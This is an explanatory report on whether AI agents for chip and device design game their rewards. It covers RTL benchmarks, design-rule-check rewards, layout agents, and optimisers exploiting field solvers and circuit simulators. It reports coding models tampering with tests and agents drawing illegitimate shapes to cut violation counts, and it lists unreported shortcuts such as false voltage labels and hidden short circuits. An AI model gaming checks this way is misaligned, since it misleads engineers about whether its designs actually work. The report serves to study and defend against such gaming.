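Most of those speed gains lasted. After the software placed and routed the designs for an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, 495 of the 569 still met the target. That is a much higher share than the 34 of 178 that Genus confirmed in SiliconGym, but the two tests differ in important ways. Wang, Li and colleagues moved to a later step of the design process, while Zhang and colleagues switched to a rival synthesis tool. SiliconGym's modules were also tiny, with a median of 16 lines of code.

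### Why one benchmark gives 100% and another 16.6%

In October 2026, NVIDIA and the startup ChipAgents released Build-a-Chip-Bench, a much harder test of chip-design agents. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The gap between this score and HORIZON's 100% could look like proof that the earlier result came from overfitting to visible tests.

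The two figures measure different things. HORIZON's figure is the share of tasks for which the agent produced a passing version after up to 82 rounds of repair, and most of those tasks involved writing or fixing a limited piece of code. Build-a-Chip-Bench, as Wang, Li and colleagues describe it, covers the whole process from a description of the computing job to a routed layout, so an agent can fail at many more points. The agents also used different models. An agent could solve every HORIZON task honestly and still do badly on Build-a-Chip-Bench.

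Other results suggest that the full process is itself hard. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 33 tasks that also run from a specification to a physical layout, and used independent programs to check the final designs. Only 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones met all the requirements. The agents failed partly because they had trouble keeping a design valid while optimising it and repairing faults they had already diagnosed. Measuring how much of HORIZON's 100% came from fitting the tests would require running new tests on HORIZON's own designs.

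### Mistakes or gaming?

No published study appears to document an RTL agent deliberately gaming its testbench. The faults in *AIChipBench* look like ordinary engineering mistakes. *AIChipBench* reports the main cause of failure for 36 of the designs that passed the public tests but not the final evaluation: 13 had faults in how the parts were connected, 13 in stored data or communication between parts, and 10 in arithmetic. An agent trying to fool the tests might instead have stored the expected answers or written code that recognised the test inputs.

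More informative feedback also led to better designs. On three tasks, Wang, Li and colleagues told some agents only which outputs were wrong, and others exactly where the stored data first went wrong. The first group had 144 of 384 attempts accepted, and the second had 295. If agents had mainly used the extra detail to fit the public tests, the hidden tests should have rejected more of their designs. Detailed feedback can therefore help an agent repair a design properly, despite the risk that Yu and colleagues describe.

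Researchers have found clear reward hacking in ordinary software, where agents are also rewarded for passing tests. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained coding models by reinforcement learning and found them looking up existing solutions and tampering with tests. After the team added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two models with the same underlying network and found exploits in 13.9% of runs for the one trained mainly through reinforcement learning and 0.6% for the other.

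RTL agents are not obviously immune to reward hacking, but the hardware studies gave them fewer chances to do it. *ChipArc*'s agent could not read the test code or the reference designs, and a separate program rejected edits to any file outside an approved list. *AIChipBench* rejects a design if the agent has changed a protected file. The remaining way to cheat is to write a circuit that behaves correctly only on the tested inputs, which can be hard to tell apart from an honest mistake.

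## What can be wrong with a layout that passes every design rule?

A clean design-rule check (DRC) means only that a layout breaks none of the manufacturer's geometric rules. The layout may still contain the wrong circuit, print badly at the factory or produce a chip that wears out early. Rewarding an agent for removing violations does not discourage these problems unless the reward also tests for them.

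### Two rules on a small layout

According to *Rule2DRC* (2026), manufacturers publish design rules both as text for engineers and as a script that a checker runs. The script applies geometric operations to the layout's layers, such as merging shapes that touch, enlarging shapes and finding where they overlap.

A hypothetical metal layer, 10 units square, has two horizontal wires that are each 8 units long and 2 wide. The gap between them is 1 unit, but the rule requires 2. A checker can test this by enlarging each wire by 1 unit, half the required spacing, on every side. The enlarged wires overlap, so the checker reports a violation. If the designer moves one wire another unit away, the enlarged wires only touch, and the layout passes.

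Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDRC*, give the example of a rule that two shapes on the lowest metal layer must be at least 20 nanometres apart from corner to corner. Two corners 15 nanometres apart both horizontally and vertically are about 21.2 nanometres apart in a straight line, so they satisfy the rule. But if the checker enlarged both shapes by 10 nanometres and kept their corners square, the enlarged shapes would overlap, and it would report a false violation. To avoid this, the checker has to round the enlarged corners or measure the distance directly.

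A density rule restricts how much metal a whole area can contain, because factories polish each layer flat and the polishing is uneven if some areas have much more metal than others. Suppose metal must cover between 20% and 70% of every 10-by-10 window. The checker merges overlapping shapes to avoid counting any area twice, cuts them off at the window's edge and adds up the remaining area. The two wires cover 32 of the 100 square units, so they pass.

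Neither rule tests whether the wires connect the right things. That is the job of the layout-versus-schematic check (LVS). If the intended circuit needs two separate wires, a few changes to the layout give these results:

| Change to the original layout | Spacing | Metal coverage | LVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | 32%, passes | passes |
| Move one wire a unit further away | passes | 32%, passes | passes |
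| Fill the gap with metal | passes | 40%, passes | fails |
| Delete both wires | passes | 0%, fails | fails |
| Replace the wires with nine separate 2-by-2 squares | passes | 36%, passes | fails |

An empty layout has no width or spacing violations, so no real circuit could score better than it on a count of those violations alone. Adding the density rule catches the empty layout but not the nine useless squares. Filling the gap is a more realistic danger, because this small edit removes the spacing violation but creates a short circuit.

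Some research systems are nevertheless designed mainly to reduce violation counts. AgentDRC, a group of cooperating language models, has the stated objective of leaving as few violations as possible after a fixed number of steps. In the same team's benchmark, *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a repair counts as successful if the layout is DRC-clean, and a separate LVS audit follows.

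### A matching circuit can still fail

LVS compares the types and sizes of devices and how they connect, but it treats a wire as a perfect connection. A real wire has resistance and capacitance. Engineers estimate these from the shapes in the layout, in a step called parasitic extraction, and include them in a simulation. In *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that lay out circuits, an amplifier layout by the language model GPT-6 Luna passed DRC and LVS but failed at the extraction step. The benchmark scores such a layout zero.

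Layouts of the same circuit can also differ greatly in quality. Another model working on that amplifier added strips of contacts that tie the silicon to a fixed voltage. The strips cut the worst disturbance from nearby electrical noise about 35-fold, from 1.31 millivolts to 37 microvolts, and increased the area by 6%. The intended circuit did not change, so a reward based only on an LVS match could not have favored the strips.

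Simulation misses problems too. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 40 analog layout tasks, including a voltage regulator that had to deliver 30 milliamps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's layout of the regulator passed DRC, LVS and all the simulations, but it routed the output current through only ten vias, the small metal plugs that connect layers. The manufacturer's limit for this kind of via is 0.48 milliamps at 90 °C, so the limit for ten is 4.8 milliamps. The design needed at least 63 vias, and GPT-6 Astra's layout of the same circuit had 462. Too much current gradually displaces the metal in a via, so the connection may work at first and fail later.

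Power delivery makes up at most 1.5% of the benchmark's total score. The difference in power delivery between the two layouts changed their totals by less than 0.01, and the layout with ten vias still scored 0.84 out of 1. An agent trained on this score would have little incentive to add the missing vias.

Trying to pass LVS can lead an agent to a worse layout. When GPT-6 Astra laid out an oscillator, it first folded a long resistor to save width, but LVS rejected the folded version because its measured length did not match the length in the circuit. The agent then used a straight resistor 203 micrometres long. All three of its attempts passed DRC, LVS and simulation, but the finished blocks were about 23 to 26 times as long as they were wide. The limit was 4, and blocks that long and narrow are hard to fit beside other circuits.

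### Legal shapes that print badly

Factories print a layout by shining light through a patterned mask. Many chips have features smaller than the wavelength of that light, so the light spreads and each printed shape depends partly on its neighbours. A wire may come out so thin that it breaks, or so wide that it touches the next one. A lithography hotspot is a pattern that is likely to print badly.

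A hotspot can obey every ordinary design rule because each rule tests only a few distances at a time. A line end may be a legal distance from the wire opposite and the wires on either side, yet print badly when all these distances are at their minimum. Covering every bad combination would take a very large number of rules.

Manufacturers have responded in two main ways. One is to restrict designers to highly regular shapes, which avoids most awkward combinations but, according to CDRinfo, gives designers less freedom to optimise their circuits. The other is to keep the ordinary rules and add a search for known bad patterns. *Design rules checking augmented with pattern matching* (Capodieci, Dai and colleagues, 2010), a patent assigned to the chip company AMD, describes a version called DRC Plus. A program first scans the layout for patterns that need more than the usual margin, and the rule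 checker then applies stricter limits only in those places.

The chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries later used DRC Plus to find shapes that could reduce the share of working chips in otherwise DRC-clean layouts, as Stalnaker describes on a Siemens blog. But DRC Plus can find only patterns that someone has put in its library. Tech Design Forums' *DRC+* explains that engineers start from a marked hotspot and decide how much of the surrounding layout to include in the pattern. Examining hotspots by hand is slow, so engineers usually started with the most severe and waived the rest.

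Simulating the printing process can find hotspots that nobody has seen before, but it is too slow to run on all of a large chip. According to Electronic Design, most major manufacturers require full simulation of small cells and blocks in advanced processes. For a whole chip, pattern matching first picks out suspicious areas, and simulation then tests those.

Hotspots are a good precedent for the first part of the reward-hacking argument, that legal layouts can be hard to manufacture. Producing such layouts doesn't require learning. A paper in the SPIE Digital Library describes a program that generates random, realistic layouts with no rule violations, so that engineers can run lithography simulation on them and look for hotspots.

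The precedent is weaker evidence about trained agents. Random generation and ordinary layout software produce hotspots without being rewarded for them, so a hotspot in an agent's layout would not show that the agent had learned to make it. Optimisation may still cause trouble, because an agent rewarded for small area will push many distances to their legal minimum. A policy that favoured one such pattern could also repeat it across many designs. To tell whether this happens, researchers would have to compare hotspots per unit of area before and after training, and none of the studies of layout agents described here does so.

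### What trained layout agents learn from

The best-known agent rewarded for fixing design-rule violations is part of NVIDIA's NVCell, which lays out standard cells, the small logic gates and storage elements that digital chips reuse many times. *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) describes how a genetic algorithm first produces candidate wiring, and a reinforcement-learned agent then adds pieces of metal on the lowest routing layer, which has the most difficult rules. The agent loses a little reward at each step and gains a lot when the number of violations on that layer falls. The router handles the other layers' rules separately.

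The agent trained on a single flip-flop, a cell that stores one bit, but it also worked on every other cell the team tried. NVCell produced layouts that passed DRC and LVS for more than 92% of over 1,000 cells in an industrial library. About 15% of the layouts were narrower than the library's version, and fewer than 2% were wider.

NVCell's design prevents the simplest shortcuts. The agent can only add metal, so it cannot remove violations by deleting wires, and the genetic algorithm counts missing connections. Adding metal could join two wires, as in the filled gap, but LVS would reject the finished cell. However, the routing program stops at the first candidate with no violations, so the reward does not favour a layout that prints reliably over one that barely passes. A hotspot in a standard cell would recur wherever a chip used that cell.

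Circuit boards offer a clearer view of how a reward can rule out the empty layout. Song, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *PCBWorld*, trained an agent to draw a board's copper tracks with KiCad, an open-source design program. Their reward uses 38 of KiCad's 62 types of check, including one for missing connections. A net is a set of points that the circuit needs to connect. If n nets have at least one violation and net i has vᵢ of them, the penalty is

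$$3\ln\left(1+\frac{n}{2}\right)+\sum_i \ln\left(1+\frac{v_i}{2}\right).$$

The agent also loses 0.002 for each millimetre of track and 0.1 for each via. An empty board with one missing connection in each of five nets has a penalty of 5.79. If the agent completes all five correctly with 100 millimetres of track and two vias, the penalty is 0.4. Without the check for missing connections, the empty board would have a penalty of zero, and adding any track would make the score worse.

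The formula also gives the agent a strong incentive to fix every fault. Fixing the first of the five faults is worth 0.87, while fixing the last is worth 1.62, as much as saving about 800 millimetres of track. This is sensible because a board with one remaining fault is no more usable than one with ten. The agent trained only on synthetic boards with four to six nets. In testing, the researchers gave it five attempts at each board and kept the one with the best score. It produced fully connected boards without counted violations on 86% of 99 small real boards and 45% of ten medium-sized ones.

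For chips, researchers have also trained agents to control the router rather than draw the wires. A router tries many paths for each wire and compares their costs, including penalties for likely rule violations. In *Accelerating Detailed Routing Convergence through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Khan and Rovinski (2025) use earlier designs to learn how to set the cost weights so that the router reaches zero violations sooner. *Routing Dense Layouts with History-Aware Offline Reinforcement Learning using LSTM* (2026) adds a memory of earlier routing rounds to help with crowded layouts. These agents have less room for strange exploits because the router still chooses the shapes.

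A layout with no violations in the router may still have some at sign-off. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoDRC* that routers usually check a simplified set of rules because the full deck would be too slow. The full deck also changes while a manufacturer is developing a process. *SCALE* (2026) describes a sub-2-nanometre circuit block that was clean under an earlier deck but had numerous errors under the latest one. Training with the earlier deck would have given an agent full reward for such a layout.

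None of these projects appears to have manufactured its agent's layouts. EvoDRC's layouts couldn't be manufactured, because its test designs use the rules of an academic 7-nanometre technology that no factory uses.

### A documented shortcut

*Who Plans, Who Edits?* (Dai and Mohammadi, 2026) reports the clearest published case of agents gaming a design-rule count. Dai and Mohammadi gave language models a layout of a digital-to-analog converter and a limited set of editing tools, and asked them to remove certain violations. One rule concerned the devices that protect a chip's outside connections from static electricity. Parts of those devices need a layer that stops the factory from coating the silicon with a low-resistance metal compound.

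To satisfy this rule, six of the first seven model configurations drew shapes over the manufacturer's fixed connection cells. So did the first run that used one model to plan and another to edit. One of them covered the area with two blocks of 21,275 and 32,400 square micrometres, which reduced the rule's violations from 122 to 20. These edits were not legitimate repairs, because the manufacturer had already qualified the cells and the new shapes would have changed how the factory made them.

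Dai and Mohammadi then blocked drawing over the fixed cells and stopped requiring the models to satisfy that rule. The shortcut did not appear again in any configuration. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear whether the block stopped it or the shortcut simply no longer had any benefit. None of the models cleared the remaining high-voltage violations, which engineers had fixed by moving whole components. The models' tools could not do that.

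If the violation count is treated as the reward, this is reward hacking in the broad sense. It is not evidence of a learned exploit, because the models worked from prompts and feedback and nobody had trained them on the violation count. The problem was specific to this task. In the main experiments, where the models had to make the converter's layout match its circuit, Dai and Mohammadi simulated 32 successful repairs, and all behaved almost exactly like the version repaired under human guidance.

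### Shortcuts that no one has reported

Other shortcuts follow from how particular checkers work, although no published study appears to show an agent using them:

- **False labels.** In another of Dai and Mohammadi's tasks, models cleared 33 violations by adding text that told the checker each wire's voltage. The repairs were legitimate, and simulation gave the same frequency and power before and after. A false voltage might have cleared the violations just as well.
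- **Uncounted faults.** PCBWorld's reward ignores KiCad's warnings about drilled holes that are too close together and copper connections that are too narrow. An agent could gain by causing such faults if they shortened the tracks, unless KiCad's routing engine prevented them.
- **Short circuits.** EvoDRC tests whether each pin still reaches the pins it should, which is simpler than LVS. As described, this test would miss an edit that joined two separate wires, because every required connection would still be there.
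- **Near misses.** An agent penalised for known hotspots could change a bad pattern just enough that the pattern search no longer recognised it, even if it still printed badly.

EvoDRC's possible blind spot matters more because the system reuses what it learns. It records how each repair changes the number of violations and uses these records to rewrite the instructions for later repairs. If a shortcut passed the connection test and lowered the count, the system could add it to those instructions and repeat it, even though the language model's weights never change. Wu and colleagues do not report this happening.

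No published study appears to show a trained policy learning to exploit a design-rule checker, but such cases could easily go unnoticed because a successful exploit lowers the violation count, which is also the result that many papers report. Song and colleagues deliberately use the same violations for training and evaluation, so that they judge the agent only on faults it was trained to avoid. Their evaluation therefore cannot reveal faults that the reward leaves out.

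Manufacturers often keep their rule decks and layouts secret, which makes outside checks harder. A company that found an exploit might therefore be unable to publish an example that others could reproduce. It might also treat the problem as an ordinary software bug, add a check and carry on training.

Trained layout agents may also have had few ways to exploit their reward. NVCell's agent can only add metal on one layer, and the routing agents only adjust cost weights. Dai and Mohammadi gave their models more freedom to draw, and most of the configurations they first tried found a shortcut without any training on the score. Using the violation count to train a model with similar freedom would be a much stronger test of whether agents learn such shortcuts.

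## How do optimisers exploit field solvers and circuit simulators?

Design-rule checkers only measure shapes, so engineers use field solvers or, for transistor circuits, circuit simulators to predict how a device will behave. A prediction can be wrong because the program solves its equations inaccurately (numerical error), because the factory makes a slightly different shape (manufacturing variation), or because the model leaves out a physical effect such as the capacitance of a wire. A more precise calculation removes only numerical error.

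### From Maxwell's equations to a grid

Maxwell's equations describe the electric and magnetic fields at every point in space and time. A computer can store only a limited number of values, so a field solver replaces the continuous problem with a finite one. Finite-difference time-domain simulation is a common method for devices that guide light. It divides space into small box-shaped cells, assigns a material to each and sends in a pulse of light. At each of thousands of short time steps, it updates the magnetic field in each cell from the differences between neighbouring electric field values, then updates the electric field from the magnetic one. A layer around the simulated region absorbs outgoing waves, which would otherwise reflect off the edge.

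The time step has an upper limit. For cubic cells of side Δx, with c the speed of light in a vacuum,

$$\Delta t \le \frac{\Delta x}{c\sqrt{3}}.$$

With 20-nanometre cells, the longest allowed time step is about 0.039 femtoseconds, so simulating one picosecond takes about 26,000 steps. A longer step makes the computed fields grow without limit, which is an obvious error. Coarse cells cause less obvious errors. Halving the cell size to reduce them requires eight times as many cells and twice as many steps, or 16 times the computation.

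Other solvers use the finite-element method, which divides space into triangles or tetrahedra. The program assumes that the field varies in a simple way within each piece and solves one large system of equations for all the pieces. It can use smaller pieces where the field changes quickly, but someone still has to decide how small.

On a grid, waves travel slightly too slowly. For a wave moving along the grid with N cells per wavelength, and a short enough time step, the relative error in speed is about

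$$\frac{\pi^2}{6N^2}.$$

Light at 1,550 nanometres, a standard wavelength in fibre optics, has a wavelength of about 445 nanometres inside silicon. Cells of 20 nanometres give N ≈ 22 cells per wavelength and an error of about 0.33%, and 10-nanometre cells reduce the error to about 0.08%.

Errors can be much larger around certain shapes. A 30-nanometre gap does not fit a 20-nanometre grid, so it may become 20 or 40 nanometres wide unless the solver blends the materials within a cell. At a perfectly sharp metal corner, the exact field rises without limit, so the computed value depends on the cell size. In a narrow gap between two pieces of metal, a strong field may change across only one or two cells. In resonant devices, light circulates many times and small errors add up. An optimiser that can choose each cell's material separately can create such shapes wherever they raise the score.

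### Checkerboards

The best-documented case of an optimiser exploiting this kind of error comes from structural engineering. Topology optimisation is used to work out where to put material in a part, for example to make the stiffest bracket of a given weight. The program divides the available space into square finite elements and selects which to fill. Sigmund and Petersson's *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* describes a recurring problem in which the finished design contains checkerboard regions of alternating solid and empty elements. A real bracket made of squares that touch only at their corners would be very weak, but a coarse finite-element model overestimates the stiffness of this pattern.

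A patch of four cells is enough to see why. Fill the lower-left and upper-right cells and leave the other two empty, so that the solid cells meet only at the centre point. A simple four-cornered element can move only at its corners, and its edges must stay straight. Now stretch the patch evenly. The lower-left cell pulls the centre point towards itself, and the upper-right cell pulls just as hard the other way. The forces balance, so both cells deform exactly as they would inside a solid sheet. If the patch repeats in every direction, half of the area carries the full load and the rest carries nothing, giving

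$$E_{\text{checkerboard}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(E + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}E,$$

where E is the stiffness of the solid material.

In a real sheet, all the force between two squares would pass through a single point, and the material around that point would give way. The model misses this because its straight edges do not let a corner squash on its own. In theory, a sheet that is equally stiff in all directions and keeps a fraction ρ of its material can have at most ρ/(3 − 2ρ) of the solid's stiffness. For half the material, that is a quarter. The model gives the checkerboard twice this maximum.

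An optimiser doesn't need luck to find the pattern. Many of these programs let each cell have a density between 0 and 1 and count its stiffness as the cube of its density, which discourages half-dense cells. Start with all four cells at a density of one half, then raise one diagonal pair by d and lower the other by d. The total weight stays the same, and the model's stiffness relative to solid material becomes

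$$\frac{(\tfrac12+d)^3+(\tfrac12-d)^3}{2} = \frac18+\frac32 d^2.$$

As d goes from 0 to ½, the score rises smoothly from one eighth to one half, so a program that follows the slope of the score will reach the checkerboard.

This is a numerical error, and the method is gradient-based optimisation of a single structure, not reinforcement learning, so there is no trained policy. But the model overrates the pattern wherever it appears, so a policy trained on many brackets could learn to use the error.

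Refining the mesh exposes a checkerboard's false stiffness only if the design stays fixed. Splitting each solid square into many small elements lets its corners deform, which lowers the apparent stiffness. But if the optimiser can redesign the part on the finer mesh, it can produce a finer checkerboard. Sigmund and Petersson describe a separate problem, in which optimisers produce qualitatively different designs on different meshes.

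### A resonator that misses its wavelength

In optics, small errors matter most in a resonator, a structure that stores light of a particular wavelength. Its quality factor, Q, measures how sharply it responds, and its bandwidth is that wavelength divided by Q. At 1,550 nanometres, a resonator with a Q of 10,000 has a bandwidth of 0.155 nanometres.

Suppose that making the waveguide one nanometre too wide moves the resonance by one nanometre, more than six times the bandwidth. If the resonance moves by δ and the bandwidth is Δλ, the response at the original wavelength falls to

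$$\frac{1}{1+(2\delta/\Delta\lambda)^2} = \frac{1}{1+(2/0.155)^2} \approx 0.6\%$$

of its peak. The simulation of the drawn shape still gives 100%.

Grid error and temperature also move a resonance. If all the light were in silicon, the 0.33% grid error from earlier would move it by about 5 nanometres. *BOSON⁻¹* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which silicon's refractive index starts at 3.48 and rises by 0.00018 per degree, which would move the resonance by about 0.08 nanometres per degree. Two degrees of warming would then be enough to move it by the whole bandwidth. For photonic crystals, which confine light with a regular pattern of holes, *Reinforcement Learning for Photonic Component Design* (Witt, Young and Chrostowski, 2023) gives 10 nanometres as a typical variation between copies of one design on the same chip.

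An optimiser rewarded for the strength of the light inside the resonator at exactly 1,550 nanometres would be drawn towards such fragile designs. When the resonator is perfectly tuned, that strength is proportional to Q, so take Q itself as the simulated score. Now let manufacturing move the resonance by any amount up to w = 5 nanometres either way, with equal probability. The average score becomes

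$$Q \cdot \frac{\Delta\lambda}{2w}\arctan\!\left(\frac{2w}{\Delta\lambda}\right).$$

| Quality factor | Simulated score | Average after manufacture | Copies that reach half their simulated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 197 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 231 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 241 | 1.6% |

From the first row to the last, the simulated score rises twentyfold but the real average rises by only 22%, and the share of copies that work as intended drops from nearly a third to about one in 65. This can happen even when the field solver makes no mistakes, if the reward is calculated from the drawn shape alone.

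Engineers can often retune a resonator with a small heater, but the heater uses power that would also have to be included in the reward. As with silicon, manufacturing imperfections reduce the optical quality and reproducibility of the diamond resonators that van Haagen, Nur and Ishihara (2025) describe in *Deep Learning-Optimized, Fabrication Error-Tolerant Photonic Crystal Nanobeam Cavities*.

### Optical devices with details too fine to make

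In inverse design, an engineer specifies what a device should do and a program finds the shape. Most of these programs follow gradients. Ma and colleagues explain that the adjoint method needs only two field simulations to calculate how changing any part of the shape would affect the score. The program can therefore adjust thousands of tiny regions at once, including some too small for the factory to print.

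Ma and colleagues designed a waveguide bend and a waveguide crossing with a standard version of this method. They then passed the finished shapes through models of lithography, etching and temperature change, and simulated the results for 20 random variations.

Gostimirovic, Grinberg and colleagues (2023) modelled manufacture differently in *Improving Fabrication Fidelity of Integrated Nanophotonic Devices Using Deep Learning*. They trained a neural network to predict how a drawn shape would turn out, using electron-microscope images of test patterns from a commercial process. They applied it to a device that sends two bands of wavelengths to separate outputs.

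| Device | Light transmitted, as drawn | Light transmitted, after modelled manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Bend (Ma and colleagues) | 99.6% | 1.4% |
| Crossing (Ma and colleagues) | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| Wavelength splitter, first output (Gostimirovic and colleagues) | 93% | 56% |
| Wavelength splitter, second output (Gostimirovic and colleagues) | 92% | 45% |

The splitter's figures are for the best wavelength in each case, so they overstate its performance. The peaks also moved by 14 and 11 nanometres, more than the 10-nanometre width of each band. Leakage into the wrong channel rose to as much as 35% of the light.

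Every optical figure in the table comes from simulation, and neither team measured light in manufactured copies of the devices. Gostimirovic and colleagues did manufacture small stars and crosses, and photographed 24 copies of each to confirm that their software could correct a layout to bring the manufactured shape closer to the intended one. This supports their predictions of shape but not of optical performance.

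Manufacturing is the main cause here, and much of its effect is systematic. The process always rounds sharp corners, fills narrow holes and washes away small islands. If an optimiser's design relies on such details, its simulated score will be too high for every copy made.

A reward that required a clean design-rule check would have rejected the splitter, because many of its features break the factory's rules. Limiting the smallest feature size isn't enough. Ma and colleagues tested a method that did so and then adjusted the mask to print the intended shape more faithfully, but its bend still fell from 93.5% to 69.1% and its crossing from 95.3% to 70.0%. Their own method included the manufacturing models in the optimisation and reached 98.2% for the bend and 96.7% for the crossing, but they evaluated these designs with the same kind of model. Such models are still imperfect. Shapes predicted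 by the best one tested in *Gen-Fab* (Azimi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) overlapped with real manufactured shapes by 89.8%.

A design's fragility also depends on the kind of structure. *High computational density nanophotonic media for machine learning inference* (2025) compares a device etched all the way through the silicon with a shallow-etched one. In simulation, the fully etched device got much worse with process variations of 20 nanometres and almost stopped working at 50, while the shallow-etched device remained satisfactory at 50. Most real processes vary by less than 20 nanometres, so the fully etched device might still work once manufactured.

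Ma and colleagues also give an example in which the reward itself was at fault, so a perfect solver and perfect manufacturing would not have fixed the designs. They wanted a device that lets light through in one direction and blocks it in the other, and scored it by the backward transmission divided by the forward transmission, where lower is better. One optimised design scored well, with a ratio of 0.025, but let through only 5.5% of the light forward and 0.14% backward. When they rewarded a related method for forward transmission instead, the resulting design let through 99% forward but also 67% backward.

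Witt and colleagues compared simulations with real chips using grating couplers, patterns of holes that pass light between an optical fibre and a chip. They simulated a conventional design and then manufactured it. The manufactured coupler's operating wavelength was well away from the simulated one, and it passed only about 13% of the light.

The team then trained a reinforcement-learning agent on measurements of manufactured chips. After six rounds of 1,250 designs, the best coupler passed about 47% of the light. Some of the good designs had holes that merged into lines, which a human designer would probably have avoided. The mismatch in wavelength shows that the simulation missed manufacturing effects, but the team had no agent trained in simulation to show whether it would have exploited them. They estimated that simulating one chip's worth of designs would have taken two years.

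### Radio devices: closer agreement, more layers of approximation

Radio-frequency devices can be easier to predict than silicon photonic ones because their wavelengths are much longer. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) generates copper patterns on a board 8 millimetres square, divided into 64 by 64 pixels, each 125 micrometres wide. At 20 gigahertz, the top of the paper's frequency range, the wavelength in air is 15 millimetres, so an error one pixel wide would be less than 1% of the wavelength. In silicon photonics, an error of 20 nanometres is more than 4% of the wavelength inside the material.

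Measurements have confirmed some of these designs. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes a neural network that predicts how thin patterned sheets respond to radio waves. The researchers searched its predictions for good designs, built three different sheets, and verified the performance of one, an absorber, by experiment. *AI-Powered Inverse Design of Ku-Band SIW Resonant Structures* (2025) describes a series of microwave filters that another team designed with deep learning, manufactured, and tested.

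Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has applied this approach to silicon chips. A neural network designed the output network of a power amplifier by Liu, Karahan and Sengupta. The amplifier delivered 47 to 89 milliwatts from 30 to 94 gigahertz and transmitted data in three bands at once. *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) describes later work in which reinforcement learning also chooses the circuit's architecture and component values, for amplifiers between 30 and 120 gigahertz.

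*End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) reports measurements of silicon chips designed this way, which are evidence that reinforcement learning against simulators can produce working designs. As with Google's TPUs, though, working chips do not show how many of the agent's other proposals would have failed.

Learned models can introduce errors of their own. Field solvers are slow, and *Toward Intelligent Electronic-Photonic Design Automation for Large-Scale Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that even the method by Ma and colleagues takes a lot of computation because it solves Maxwell's equations repeatedly. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to imitate the solver. Dreossi and colleagues report that their designs match the target within 0.77 decibels (about 19% in power) on average, with a standard deviation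 of 1.28 decibels, but those figures come from such a network. An optimiser that searches the network's predictions can select a pattern that the network overrates and the solver would reject. A better solver won't help unless someone runs it on the result.

Pixelated metal also raises a form of the checkerboard problem. Whether current flows between two copper squares that meet only at a corner depends on how the solver's mesh treats that point and how much metal the factory removes. None of these studies reports an optimiser exploiting such contacts, but the conditions are the same as in the structural case, with manufacturing variation added.

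At higher frequencies, the advantage of long wavelengths shrinks. *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* points out that unwanted coupling between parts of the circuit also has more influence, so performance becomes more sensitive to the exact layout.

### Sizing transistors in an analog circuit

In analog sizing, the circuit diagram, or schematic, is fixed, and the optimiser chooses values such as transistor widths and capacitor sizes. A circuit simulator then computes the gain, speed and power. The fastest simulation uses only the schematic, in which wires have no resistance or capacitance.

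Schematic simulation omits wiring capacitance, and rewarding speed makes the resulting error worse. A node with less capacitance can change voltage faster, so an optimiser has a reason to shrink the transistors connected to it. Suppose an important node has 200 femtofarads of transistor capacitance in one design and 20 in another, and real wiring adds 10 to each. If speed is inversely proportional to capacitance, the wiring slows the first design by about 5% and the second by a third. The simulation overestimates the second design's speed far more because the optimiser has reduced the transistor capacitance but not the wiring capacitance. Simulating the extracted layout can restore most of this missing physical effect.

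A circuit simulator models each transistor with equations instead of solving the physics inside it. Engineers have fitted the equations' constants to transistors of certain sizes, at certain voltages and temperatures. Outside that range the equations still return an answer, but nobody has checked it. An optimiser that found unusually high gain at an unusual size could be exploiting a bad extrapolation. Sizing programs reduce this risk by limiting the choices in advance, and the studies discussed here report no case of such exploitation.

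A circuit tuned at a single corner, such as typical transistors and a supply of exactly 3.3 volts, may fail when the supply drops to 3.0 volts. *PPAAS* (2025) trains a reinforcement-learning agent across many corners, including supplies 0.3 volts above and below normal. Its results on two amplifiers, a comparator and a voltage regulator all come from simulation.

### An agent that moved from schematic to layout

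The best-known reinforcement-learning study of analog sizing gives a rare test of what happens when the simulator changes. Settaluri, Haj-Ali and colleagues (2020), in *AutoCkt*, trained an agent to meet requested targets for gain, speed and other properties. At each step the agent sees the circuit's simulated performance and the targets, and raises, lowers or keeps each component value. For a property that must reach a target o*, the reward includes

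$$\min\left\{\frac{o-o^*}{o+o^*},\,0\right\},$$

where o is the simulated value. If the target gain is 300, a gain of 200 costs the agent 0.2, while gains of 300 and 3,000 both cost nothing.

With this cap, the agent earns no extra reward for an absurdly high gain that only a faulty model would allow. The reward can also include quantities to minimise, such as power, which have no cap. However, the cap still lets designs sit right at their targets, with no margin for error.

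The trained agent met 963 of 1,000 new targets on a two-stage amplifier modelled in 45-nanometre technology, using 27 simulations on average. An agent making random changes met 38 of them. Settaluri and colleagues then trained another agent on a harder amplifier in TSMC's 16-nanometre technology. This amplifier uses positive feedback, which makes it more sensitive to wiring than an ordinary one. The agent met all 500 test targets in schematic simulation, taking about 10 steps for each.

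The team moved this agent to simulations that included the layout's wiring and took the worst result across several operating conditions. Without further training, it met all 40 targets they tried, and all 40 layouts passed the layout-versus-schematic check. It needed 23 steps on average instead of 10, and each simulation took 91 seconds instead of 2.4.

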